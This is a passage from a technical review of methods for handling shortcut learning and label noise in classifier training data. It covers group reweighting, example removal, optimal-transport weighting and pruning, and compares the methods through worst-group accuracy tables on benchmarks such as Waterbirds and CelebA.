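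The paper's clearest result is on CelebA-Age, where the task is to tell young from old faces and gender is the shortcut. The training set has 40,000 examples that align with the shortcut and 10,000 that conflict with it, so balancing removes 30,000. Removing about 10,000 chosen examples gave higher worst-group accuracy than balancing did. Many of the examples with the most negative scores were mislabelled as well as aligned with the shortcut. They included people labelled "young" who had grey hair, or platinum blond hair that an annotator had recorded as grey. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing mislabelled examples.

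The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Jain and colleagues report. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, keeps all examples and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Group balancing by removal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
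| Group balancing by resampling | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Data attribution | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Data attribution, automatic | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

Random balancing provides most of the improvement on CelebA hair colour and Waterbirds, but almost none on MultiNLI. There, data attribution gains nearly nine points and Mulchandani and Kim's removal of hard examples gains ten from a similar baseline, so the choice of which aligned examples to remove matters much more. The automatic result for MultiNLI deserves less weight than the others because the experimenters inspected the possible divisions of the data and picked one that separated examples with and without negation.

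Small differences between methods mean little. Group DRO's published score on Waterbirds is 72.5% in this table, 86.0% in Mulchandani and Kim's, and 91.4% in Fazla and Hashemi's. Last-layer retraining also has an advantage on Waterbirds because it trains on the validation set, which has 133 images from the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set.

Adding up the examples' individual scores also only approximates the effect of removing them together. If a network can learn the same shortcut from either of two nearly identical photographs, removing just one changes little, so both may score near zero even though removing both would help. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of examples. It also notes that picking the individually most influential examples tends to produce a redundant set.

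### When conflicting examples are scarce

Most of these benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of conflicting examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with far fewer in four of five image tasks. Those four tasks used 800 training and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that matched the label 98% of the time. That left eight training and two validation images in each conflicting group. The fifth task used an unmodified medical dataset of ovarian follicles, with at least 93 training images per group.

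Last-layer retraining, Group DRO and three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour were each applied to the same biased network. Of the explanation-based methods, P-ClArC removes the direction associated with the shortcut from the network's internal representation, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds examples that conflict with the shortcut instead of removing examples that align with it. It alters an image until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the correct label is still the same, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

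The table shows worst-group accuracy when all methods that need group labels have the correct ones.

| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
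| Cancer in tissue (colour cast of the hospital) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did poorly on the first four tasks and best on the fifth. In the first four, its balanced set had only 32 images, eight per group, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was too small to change the last layer much. The follicle set in the fifth task had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly. These results probably understate what the method can do, because Delzer and Bender took the balanced sets from the training data to keep the comparison equal, while the method's developers recommend new data.

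CFKD had the highest average accuracy over groups in six of nine comparisons. This is less impressive because its teacher, a network trained on a balanced version of the data, gave it information that the other methods lacked, and because Bender helped to develop CFKD. In a second version of the cancer task, where only one group was rare, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD.

Choosing the best version of a corrected network was also unreliable, because measured accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This is a serious problem if, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found, group labels are most useful for model selection. When Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups by clustering explanations of the network's answers, they got no usable labels for the hair-colour task. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the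 rare groups belonged there.

Having several shortcuts at once makes the groups even smaller. Bender, Delzer and colleagues also point out this limit in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). With two classes and three shortcuts that are each present or absent, there are 16 groups. If each shortcut independently contradicts the label in 5% of examples, all three do so in 0.0125%. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would contain fewer than one such image on average, so balancing might have none to use.

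### When the shortcut matches every label

Removing examples can still help when one group is empty. In the CelebA glasses data, no women wore glasses, but half of the men didn't either, so the network still had to learn something about faces. If all the men had worn glasses, the network could have fitted every label using glasses alone.

If a shortcut matches every label in the full dataset, it also matches every label in any subset, so no method of selecting examples can break the correlation. A network can then reach zero loss using either the shortcut or the core feature, and simplicity bias favours whichever is easier to learn. Reweighting doesn't help either, because there are no conflicting examples to give more weight. Group balancing, last-layer retraining and Group DRO all need examples from every group.

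The missing information has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from new photographs of men without glasses. CFKD can also work because it creates its own conflicting examples. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which it reduced bias even when the conflicting groups were empty. The method still needs a teacher who can recognise the correct label without the shortcut.

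## Can reweighting cope with wrong labels and shortcuts together?

Reweighting can cope with both faults, but not if the weights come from the loss alone. Methods that give more weight to high-loss examples work well against shortcuts when the labels are correct, but they can do worse than no reweighting when 10 to 30% of labels are wrong. The best results so far come from methods that compare the training examples with a small reference set of trustworthy labels. With 30% label noise, one such method still reaches a worst-group accuracy of 85% on Waterbirds.

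### Opposite weights for the same loss

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, describe the remedies for shortcuts and label noise as exact opposites. Remedies for shortcuts emphasise the examples that a network finds hard, while remedies for label noise reduce their influence.

For example, suppose a batch has 20 images, all with a forest background: 18 sparrows labelled "landbird", one mallard correctly labelled "waterbird", and one sparrow wrongly labelled "waterbird". The network relies on the background and gives every image a probability of 0.95 for "landbird". Each correctly labelled sparrow pushes the network towards using both the bird and the background, with a strength of 0.05. The mallard pushes it towards the bird and away from the background, with a strength of 0.95. The mislabelled sparrow pushes it away from both, also with a strength of 0.95.

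| Treatment | Push from the mallard | Push from the mislabelled sparrow | Net push towards the bird | Net push towards the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.90 | −1.00 |
| GCE (q = 0.7) | 0.12 | 0.12 | +0.87 | +0.63 |
| High-loss images × 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | +0.90 | −94.1 |
| Mallard × 50, mislabelled sparrow removed | 47.5 | 0 | +48.4 | −46.6 |

The robust loss GCE gives both images almost no weight, so the network relies on the forest even more. Multiplying both images' weights by 50 overcomes that reliance, but the network then learns that a forest means "waterbird". The two images' effects on what it learns about birds cancel out, so it learns no more about them than it did with equal weights. The network learns about birds only with the treatment in the last row, which requires knowing which of the two labels is wrong.

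Relabelling has the same difficulty. Fan and Li's method, TRACE, scores the recorded label and the model's guess separately, so a low score for the label doesn't by itself raise the score of the guess. It improved several existing methods by 0.5 to 1.2 points on average. But it scores the guess by the model's confidence, and a network that relies on backgrounds classifies the mallard as a landbird with high confidence. If the recorded label scores 0.1 and the guess 0.95, TRACE gives the wrong guess about 90% of the weight in the new target.

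### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_m(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. Each group has a weight q_g, and training alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
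2. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss, q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_mL_m.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. With η at 0.1, the first group's weight rises from 25% to 27% after one update, and to 54% after ten if the losses stay the same.

The method fails if the network can fit every training example, because the losses of all groups then approach zero. With the usual settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, and the CelebA result was no better than with standard training. A much stronger penalty on large network weights raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. Adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%. The term makes training focus more on small groups, which the network overfits more easily.

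If the recorded labels determine the groups, a mislabelled image also ends up in the wrong group. With 20% symmetric noise, the Waterbirds group "waterbirds on land" would contain about 45 real waterbirds and 700 mislabelled landbirds. About 94% of the group's labels would be wrong, so its loss would stay high and Group DRO would keep raising its weight.

Coloured MNIST supports this explanation. Its colours follow the recorded labels, so all groups have the same 25% noise rate. Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for Group DRO on this dataset, close to the 75% that a model would get if it identified every digit perfectly by shape.

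### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, or JTT, needs no group labels for the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, infer which examples need more weight from a first model's mistakes:

1. Train a first model in the standard way, but stop early enough that it has not fitted the hard examples.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E.
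3. Train a second model on all the data, with each example in E counting λ times:

loss = λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set. More than half of the set were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Those images helped too, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without them.

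Mislabelled images are much less desirable in the error set. At 10% noise, the roughly 456 mislabelled images with matching backgrounds could make up about two thirds of it. For landbirds on land, wrong labels then outweigh correct ones in the second model's training when λ exceeds (1 − e)/e, where e is the noise rate. This threshold is 9 at 10% noise and 4 at 20%.

Above the limit, the second model learns to label landbirds on land as waterbirds. This could explain why JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls far below chance, to 6.0% at 20% label noise and 2.7% at 30%.

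### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, applies a similar idea to the last layer only. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, proceed as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into parts of 80% and 20%.
2. Train a network on the larger part in the standard way until it fits the data.
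3. Apply the network to the smaller part and record the probability pᵢ that it gives to each label.
4. Give each image in the smaller part a weight proportional to βᵢ × exp(−γpᵢ), where βᵢ is one over the number of images in that part with the same label.
5. Retrain the last layer on the weighted images, with a penalty for moving far from its original values.

As in ordinary last-layer retraining, the last layer learns from images that the network hasn't memorised, so the mistakes that a shortcut causes still show up in pᵢ.

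The number γ sets how much extra weight badly predicted images get. At γ = 0, the weights only balance the two classes, and waterbirds on land get about 2.5% of the total weight. At γ = 4.4, that group's share rises to 31%, and the other three groups get between 15 and 31% each. At this setting, the mallard in the forest (p = 0.05) has about 52 times the weight of a correctly labelled sparrow there (p = 0.95), before the class factor is applied.

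The mislabelled sparrow has the same p as the mallard, and therefore the same weight. With 20% noise, the smaller part of Waterbirds would contain about 182 mislabelled images with matching backgrounds and 38 correctly labelled images with conflicting backgrounds. The mislabelled images would therefore have almost five times the total weight of the images AFR is meant to find.

AFR has a partial safeguard, because its user chooses γ by worst-group accuracy on validation data and can set it close to zero if reweighting does harm. Jo and colleagues give this as the reason AFR was stable on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of a demographic identity are a shortcut to the label "toxic". AFR's worst-group accuracy there fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% as label noise rose to 30%.

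### Selecting examples by uncertainty

Filtering out wrong labels before correcting for shortcuts doesn't solve the problem, because the filters can also remove valuable conflicting examples. Ahn and Yun tested several filters, including AUM, Co-teaching and DivideMix, on data with both wrong labels and shortcuts. In one case, almost all the filters reduced about 5,000 wrong labels to nearly zero but removed conflicting examples too. When Ahn and Yun gave the conflicting examples 50 times the usual weight during training, the filters could remove wrong labels and keep these examples. Reweighting before filtering therefore works, but it requires a way to find conflicting examples that doesn't also select wrong labels.

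Their method, DENEB, uses the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures the model's uncertainty:

H(x) = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K]

DENEB first trains a deliberately biased model on low-loss images, which are mostly shortcut-aligned and correctly labelled. It then samples each training image with a probability proportional to the entropy of the biased model's prediction for it. The entropy formula doesn't include the recorded label, so mislabelling an image can't directly change its entropy. DENEB trains the final model on these samples with GCE to limit the effect of the remaining label noise.

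Suppose the biased model gives a sparrow in a forest class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but gives the mallard 0.60 and 0.40 because the bird and the background point to different classes. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.67, so DENEB samples the mallard about 3.4 times as often as the sparrow, whatever their labels. But if the model uses only the background, it is equally confident about both images, and their entropies are the same.

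Ahn and Yun measured average accuracy on test data without the shortcut. In their ten-class Coloured MNIST, each digit usually has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class usually has its own kind of image damage, such as blur.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Coloured MNIST, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting, 50% noise |
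|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% |
| JTT | 63.2% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| GCE | 19.5% | 73.5% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| DivideMix | 20.5% | 33.7% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| DENEB | 91.8% | 94.6% | 26.1% | 35.3% |

DivideMix, which works well on CIFAR-10N, performs worse than standard training in all four cases. DENEB's gains on Coloured MNIST are very large, but its lead of 0.6 points in the first CIFAR-10 case is within the variation between runs. On two datasets of real photographs with 10% noise, DENEB improved on standard training by about 8 and 4 points. Ahn and Yun tuned DENEB on validation data with the same faults as the training data, so using it in practice requires neither correct labels nor group labels.

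*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) introduced END, which also selects examples by predictive uncertainty instead of loss. It requires two full rounds of training. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls only from 82.8% without added noise to 81.8% at 30% noise, but other methods score well above 82.8% on the same data without added noise.

### Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours

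Another approach is to correct the labels first and then use a loss-based method. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called KNN-RAD. It replaces each image's label with the majority label among the image's k nearest neighbours in a network's embedding, then applies RAD, which resembles JTT but retrains only the last layer.

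The vote works very well when an image's neighbours belong to its own class and the noise is spread evenly. With 21 such neighbours and 30% noise, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. In tests by Stromberg and colleagues, 30% noise reduced RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.2% to 19.5%, while KNN-RAD still reached 86.9%.

Those tests were easier than most real cases because the embeddings came from a network trained on correct labels, and only the labels used to retrain the last layer were noisy. When Jo and colleagues exposed the whole procedure to label noise, KNN-RAD's accuracy at 30% noise fell to 68.9%.

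### Weights from optimal transport

Jo and colleagues propose POTER, which replaces the loss with a comparison between the training set and a small reference set. The reference images come from the validation set and have correct labels and known groups.

The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Each training image is like a pile of sand, and each reference image is like a hole. The sand fills the holes exactly, and the cost of moving it rises with distance. If πᵢⱼ is the amount of sand moved from pile i to hole j and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit, optimal transport finds the values of πᵢⱼ that minimise the sum of πᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ over all pairs.

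The solution also gives each pile a potential fᵢ. This is the rate at which the total cost would change if that pile were slightly larger, apart from a constant that is the same for all piles. A high potential means that the training set already has too many images like this one, or that the image is unlike anything in the reference set. POTER uses the potentials as follows:

1. Choose a reference set. For the standard Waterbirds test, this is the 599 validation images whose background conflicts with the bird. For tests with symmetric noise, the set contains equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images in each class.
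2. Embed all images with a network pretrained on ImageNet that has never been trained on the task.
3. Solve the transport problem separately for each recorded class, with the squared distance between embeddings as the cost.
4. Convert the potentials into weights:

   wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / [exp(−f₁/τ) + exp(−f₂/τ) + … + exp(−fₙ/τ)]

5. Rescale the weights so that each class has the same total, cap the largest ones, and train a network once with the weighted examples.

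The weight formula is the exact solution to a trade-off between a low average potential and nearly equal weights. A small τ concentrates the weight on the images with the lowest potentials. Step 3 has to separate the images by class because a landbird on water might otherwise match a waterbird on water, which has the same background.

In the simplest case, the class "waterbird" has one reference image, a duck in a forest. All the mass goes to that image, so each training image's potential equals its cost. Suppose the costs are 1 for the mallard in a forest, 4 for a gull on a lake and 6 for the mislabelled sparrow. With τ = 2, their weights are 77%, 17% and 6%. The mallard and the sparrow had the same loss but now have very different weights, provided that the embedding represents both the birds and the forest.

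With many reference images, optimal transport also accounts for crowding. Each reference image can receive only a limited amount of mass, so when hundreds of similar training images lie near one reference image, most of their mass has to go elsewhere and their potentials rise. When Jo and colleagues replaced the potentials with simple distances to the nearest reference images, which don't reflect crowding, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without added noise fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

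Waterbirds on land received an average weight of 10.2, and landbirds on water received 6.3. Equal weighting would give each image a weight of 1. Together, these conflicting images made up 5% of the images but received about 36% of the total weight. Weights also varied within groups. A waterbird whose background showed both land and water received more weight than a typical one on open water.

### Results with symmetric noise

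Jo and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies for training sets with symmetric noise. They ran Group DRO, AFR, KNN-RAD and POTER themselves and took the figures for JTT and END from the paper that introduced END.

| Dataset | Method | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
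| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
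| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, Group DRO and AFR score about ten points below the 62.6% that standard training reaches without added noise. Group DRO has group labels for the whole training set but does no better than AFR, so knowing the groups evidently helps little when many labels are wrong.

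POTER has the highest accuracy at every noise level except 0% on Waterbirds, where KNN-RAD leads by 0.1 points. Its lead over END is less certain, because on CelebA at 30% noise the two differ by 0.4 points, while END's result varies by about 3 points between runs. POTER's main advantage over END is that it also does well when few labels are wrong.

On CivilComments, POTER has no clear advantage. At 30% noise it reaches 63.1%, compared with 63.3% for AFR and 62.9% for KNN-RAD, while Group DRO falls to 50.1%. The main imbalance there is that harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones, so balancing the two classes already provides much of the benefit.

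### Wrong labels concentrated in minority groups

Jo and colleagues also changed labels only in the groups that matter most, which are the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds and the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. The noise rates in the table apply to these groups, so even the highest rate, 60%, affects only about 3% of all Waterbirds labels and 0.5% of all CelebA labels.

| Noise rate in the minority groups | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
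|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

A neighbour vote makes labels less accurate when most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong. If all 21 neighbours of an image belong to its own group and each has a 60% chance of being mislabelled, the majority is wrong 83% of the time. This can't fully explain KNN-RAD's poor results, because it already does badly at 40%, where such a vote should still correct most errors. Some neighbours of a waterbird on land are probably landbirds with a similar background, and their correct labels add to the votes for "landbird".

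POTER's 78.3% at 60% noise is more impressive than it may look, because at that rate the background predicts the recorded labels better than the bird does. POTER therefore has to learn that the bird matters from the reference set and the pretrained embedding. Jo and colleagues compared POTER only with KNN-RAD in this setting. Including END would have been useful, since it held up well under symmetric noise.

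### What the reference set costs

Calculating POTER's potentials took less than five seconds on every dataset, once the embeddings were available. Building the reference set takes the most effort, because somebody has to identify the shortcut, find images that contradict it and check their labels.

The reference set used to compute the weights can be small. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with a random tenth of the 599 reference images and 90.9% with all of them. However, the experiment left all other settings unchanged, and POTER normally uses the whole group-labelled validation set of 1,199 images to choose those settings. Sixty images may therefore not be enough to run the whole method.

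Some errors in the reference labels are tolerable too:

| Noise rate in the reference labels | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 82.5% |

In the last case, 30% noise means that about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" are really landbirds, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds in that set by 466 to 133. But the training labels had no added noise in this test. Jo and colleagues didn't test the method with many errors in both the training and reference sets, which is a likely situation if the same annotators labelled both.

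They also ran POTER without any group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and choosing the settings by average accuracy. It still reached 89.3%. This probably depends on the Waterbirds validation set, which splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data would have the same shortcut, so using it as the reference would favour the aligned images.

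Group labels may become easier to obtain. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask an expert to mark the shortcut in a few images. They average the embeddings for each value of the shortcut, then give every other image the value whose average is most similar to that image's embedding. Weighting a simple classifier by these estimated groups raised worst-group accuracy from 58.1% to 79.4% on Waterbirds, and from 35.6% to 71.0% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays where medical devices are the shortcut. The procedure doesn't correct class labels, and they did not test it with label noise.

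A comparison with last-layer retraining is also missing, and it is an important one. Anyone who has several hundred correctly labelled images from every group could retrain the last layer on them instead of using them to compute weights. Jo and colleagues tested a version of last-layer retraining that uses the training set, and only without added noise. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on a group-balanced set and got 92.3% on Waterbirds with correct labels and 78.1% when 30% of the labels were wrong, though their network had learned its features from correct labels. If features learned from noisy labels are nearly as good, retraining on a correctly labelled reference set could match POTER's 85.3% more simply.

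## When does cleaning fail or do harm?

Cleaning does harm when it removes examples that the rest of the training set can't replace, such as images that contradict a shortcut or correctly labeled images of rare things. It can also fail because people find only some of the faulty examples, or find them after training. Missed label errors do limited damage if they are random, but a few missed examples of a shortcut can be enough for the model to still learn the shortcut.

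### How filtering can strengthen a shortcut

When a shortcut is strong, a filter for label errors keeps mostly shortcut-aligned examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured the consequences on ten datasets with known shortcuts. They scored every example in five ways. Three scores came from a trial model (EL2N, forgetting counts and prediction entropy), and two measured how far an example's embedding was from the centre of its cluster or class. They kept the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring ones, those near the median, or a sample from the whole range, balancing the classes as far as they could each time.

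The table gives worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets after training on 40% of the data, with EL2N as the measure of difficulty. The method in the last column needs group labels.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| Coloured MNIST, ten colours | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
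| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

The group sizes in Waterbirds explain why training on the easiest images works so badly there. Keeping 40% of the data leaves about 959 images per class. For waterbirds, this drops the hardest 154 of 1,113 images, which probably include most of the 56 waterbirds on land. The easiest 959 of the 3,682 landbirds probably include few of the 184 on water. The network therefore trains on hardly any images in which the bird and background don't match. Its average accuracy was still 95.2%, compared with 96.6% for the random selection, so a user who checked only the average would have noticed little.

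Dharmasiri and colleagues consider the two embedding scores less risky because, on realistic datasets, the scores are almost unrelated to whether an example contradicts the shortcut. A subset chosen by either score therefore contains about as many conflicting examples as a random one. Some risk remains, because worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 37.1% to 69.2% depending on which part of the ranking by distance from the cluster centre was kept.

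### Why keeping the hardest examples can also fail

The pattern reverses on CelebA, and a likely reason is how the experiment balanced the classes. A balanced selection of 40% of CelebA needs about 65,100 photographs, or 32,550 per class, but the training set has only about 24,300 blond people. Every selection therefore contains all of them, including the 1,387 blond men, and the score affects only which dark-haired people are kept. The hardest of those are presumably people whose hair is nearly blond. A network trained on them predicts "blond" less often and misses many blond men. A network trained on the easiest dark-haired people predicts "blond" more often, which improves accuracy on blond men but lowers average accuracy from 94.9% to 88.0%. When the selections grew to 60% of the data and overlapped more, the gap in worst-group accuracy shrank from 41 points to 11.

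Training on the hardest examples worked better than training on a random selection only when the subset contained more than about 10% of the data for Waterbirds, or about 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments. For one very small subset size on Waterbirds, the hardest images gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%, compared with 44.7% for random images and 89.0% for a random selection with balanced groups. This is surprising, because the hardest images also contained the largest share of conflicting ones.

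To find the cause, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of images from each group and varied only their difficulty. Choosing the hardest images within each group worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Balancing the groups is evidently not enough if the images in them are poor examples of their class.

Wrong labels can make the hardest images harmful to keep. Suppose that 1% of Waterbirds labels, or 48 images, are wrong, and that these images rank as the hardest. They would make up half of a subset containing the hardest 2% of the data, but only 2.5% of a subset containing the hardest 40%. Dropping the hardest 3% before selecting would remove all 48, along with up to 96 correctly labelled images, many of which probably have backgrounds that don't match their labels. Dropping them is still worthwhile when the subset is tiny. In the experiments, dropping the hardest 3% improved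 worst-group accuracy for subsets of 2% and 5% on Waterbirds, even though it left a stronger shortcut in the data. Choosing images of median difficulty also helped at those sizes, but at 10% it did worse than keeping the hardest.

For users without group labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping a subset of hard examples that is large enough to do at least as well as a random subset of the same size. Mulchandani and Kim instead recommend removing hard examples when the shortcut is weak. The comparison with a random subset is easy to run, and it shows when a small, hard subset makes the model fail, because average accuracy falls too. It doesn't detect the mistake of keeping only easy examples, because that often gives high average accuracy.

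### Pruning away whole classes

Selection by score can also remove entire classes. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) studied methods that prune a dataset to save computation. One of these, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples for which the predicted probability of the recorded label fluctuates most during training. On CIFAR-100 with a 19-layer network, it was arguably the best method by average accuracy. But when it kept 10% of the images, some classes had none left, and it had removed the most from the classes on which the network was least accurate. A plausible explanation is that the recorded label's probability stays low for images from a class the network never learns, so the method discards them. Average accuracy can hide this, because misclassifying every image in five of a hundred equally sized classes lowers it by at most five points.

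In a simple model, the error rate of the worse class is lowest when class sizes are proportional to the classes' standard deviations. The two classes are normally distributed along a line, with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and the classifier separates them at the threshold that makes the fewest errors overall. With classes of equal size, it misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If the narrow class has half as many examples as the wide one, the best threshold moves and both error rates become 9.1%.

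The effect on the threshold also depends on which examples are removed. A rule that deletes the examples closest to their class average takes more from the narrow class too, but it barely moves the threshold because those examples lie far from it. Random deletion removes examples from all parts of the narrow class, including near the threshold.

The remedy, DRoP, therefore sets a quota for each class and deletes at random within it. To keep a share d of the whole dataset, it first trains a network on all the data and measures its error on validation images:

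share of class k to keep = d × (error on class k) / (average error)

Suppose two classes of 500 images each have error rates of 10% and 40%, and the user wants to keep half of the data. The average error rate is 25%, so DRoP keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one, or 100 and 400 images. If a class has fewer images than its quota, DRoP keeps them all and divides the unfilled places among the other classes.

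Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average accuracy by just under six points. Keeping all the data and giving more weight to high-error classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. The removal method was also competitive on Waterbirds with several methods that train on the full dataset, including JTT.

DRoP keeps more data from classes with high error, on the assumption that those classes are hard to recognise. But a class can also have high error because annotators mislabelled much of it, and DRoP would then keep more of the data with the worst labels. Vysogorets and colleagues did not add label noise to their experiments.

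### Rare but correct examples

A filter can remove a correctly labelled image of something rare because it resembles a labelling error. For example, if CIFAR-10 contained only one hairless cat, a filter might remove it.

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that such losses can substantially reduce accuracy. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of image that each occur only once or twice. A learner can't distinguish a single example of a rare kind from an image with a wrong label. If it memorises neither, it avoids learning the wrong labels but also fails on new images of the rare kinds. When the tail is long enough, the best possible accuracy requires memorising unusual examples, including mislabelled ones. If 2,000 training images are each the only example of their kind, and each kind accounts for one in 50,000 new images, these kinds together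 make up 4% of new images. A filter that removed all 2,000 could then lower accuracy by up to four percentage points.

Feldman's definition of memorisation, as Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, restate it, compares networks trained with and without an example:

memorisation = P(correct prediction if trained with the example) − P(correct prediction if trained without it)

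"Correct" here means matching the recorded label. As with self-influence, an ordinary cat scores close to zero. If a network predicts the recorded label for the hairless cat 98% of the time after training on it and 5% of the time without training on it, the cat's score is 0.93.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated these scores in 2020 by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They also looked for pairs of a training image and a test image where training on the first made the network much more likely to classify the second correctly. In CIFAR-100, just under a thousand memorised training images were in such a pair. Removing those training images lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 images at random. This is strong evidence that some memorised images are valuable, but not that most are, because Feldman and Zhang selected the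 ones that had helped on test images.

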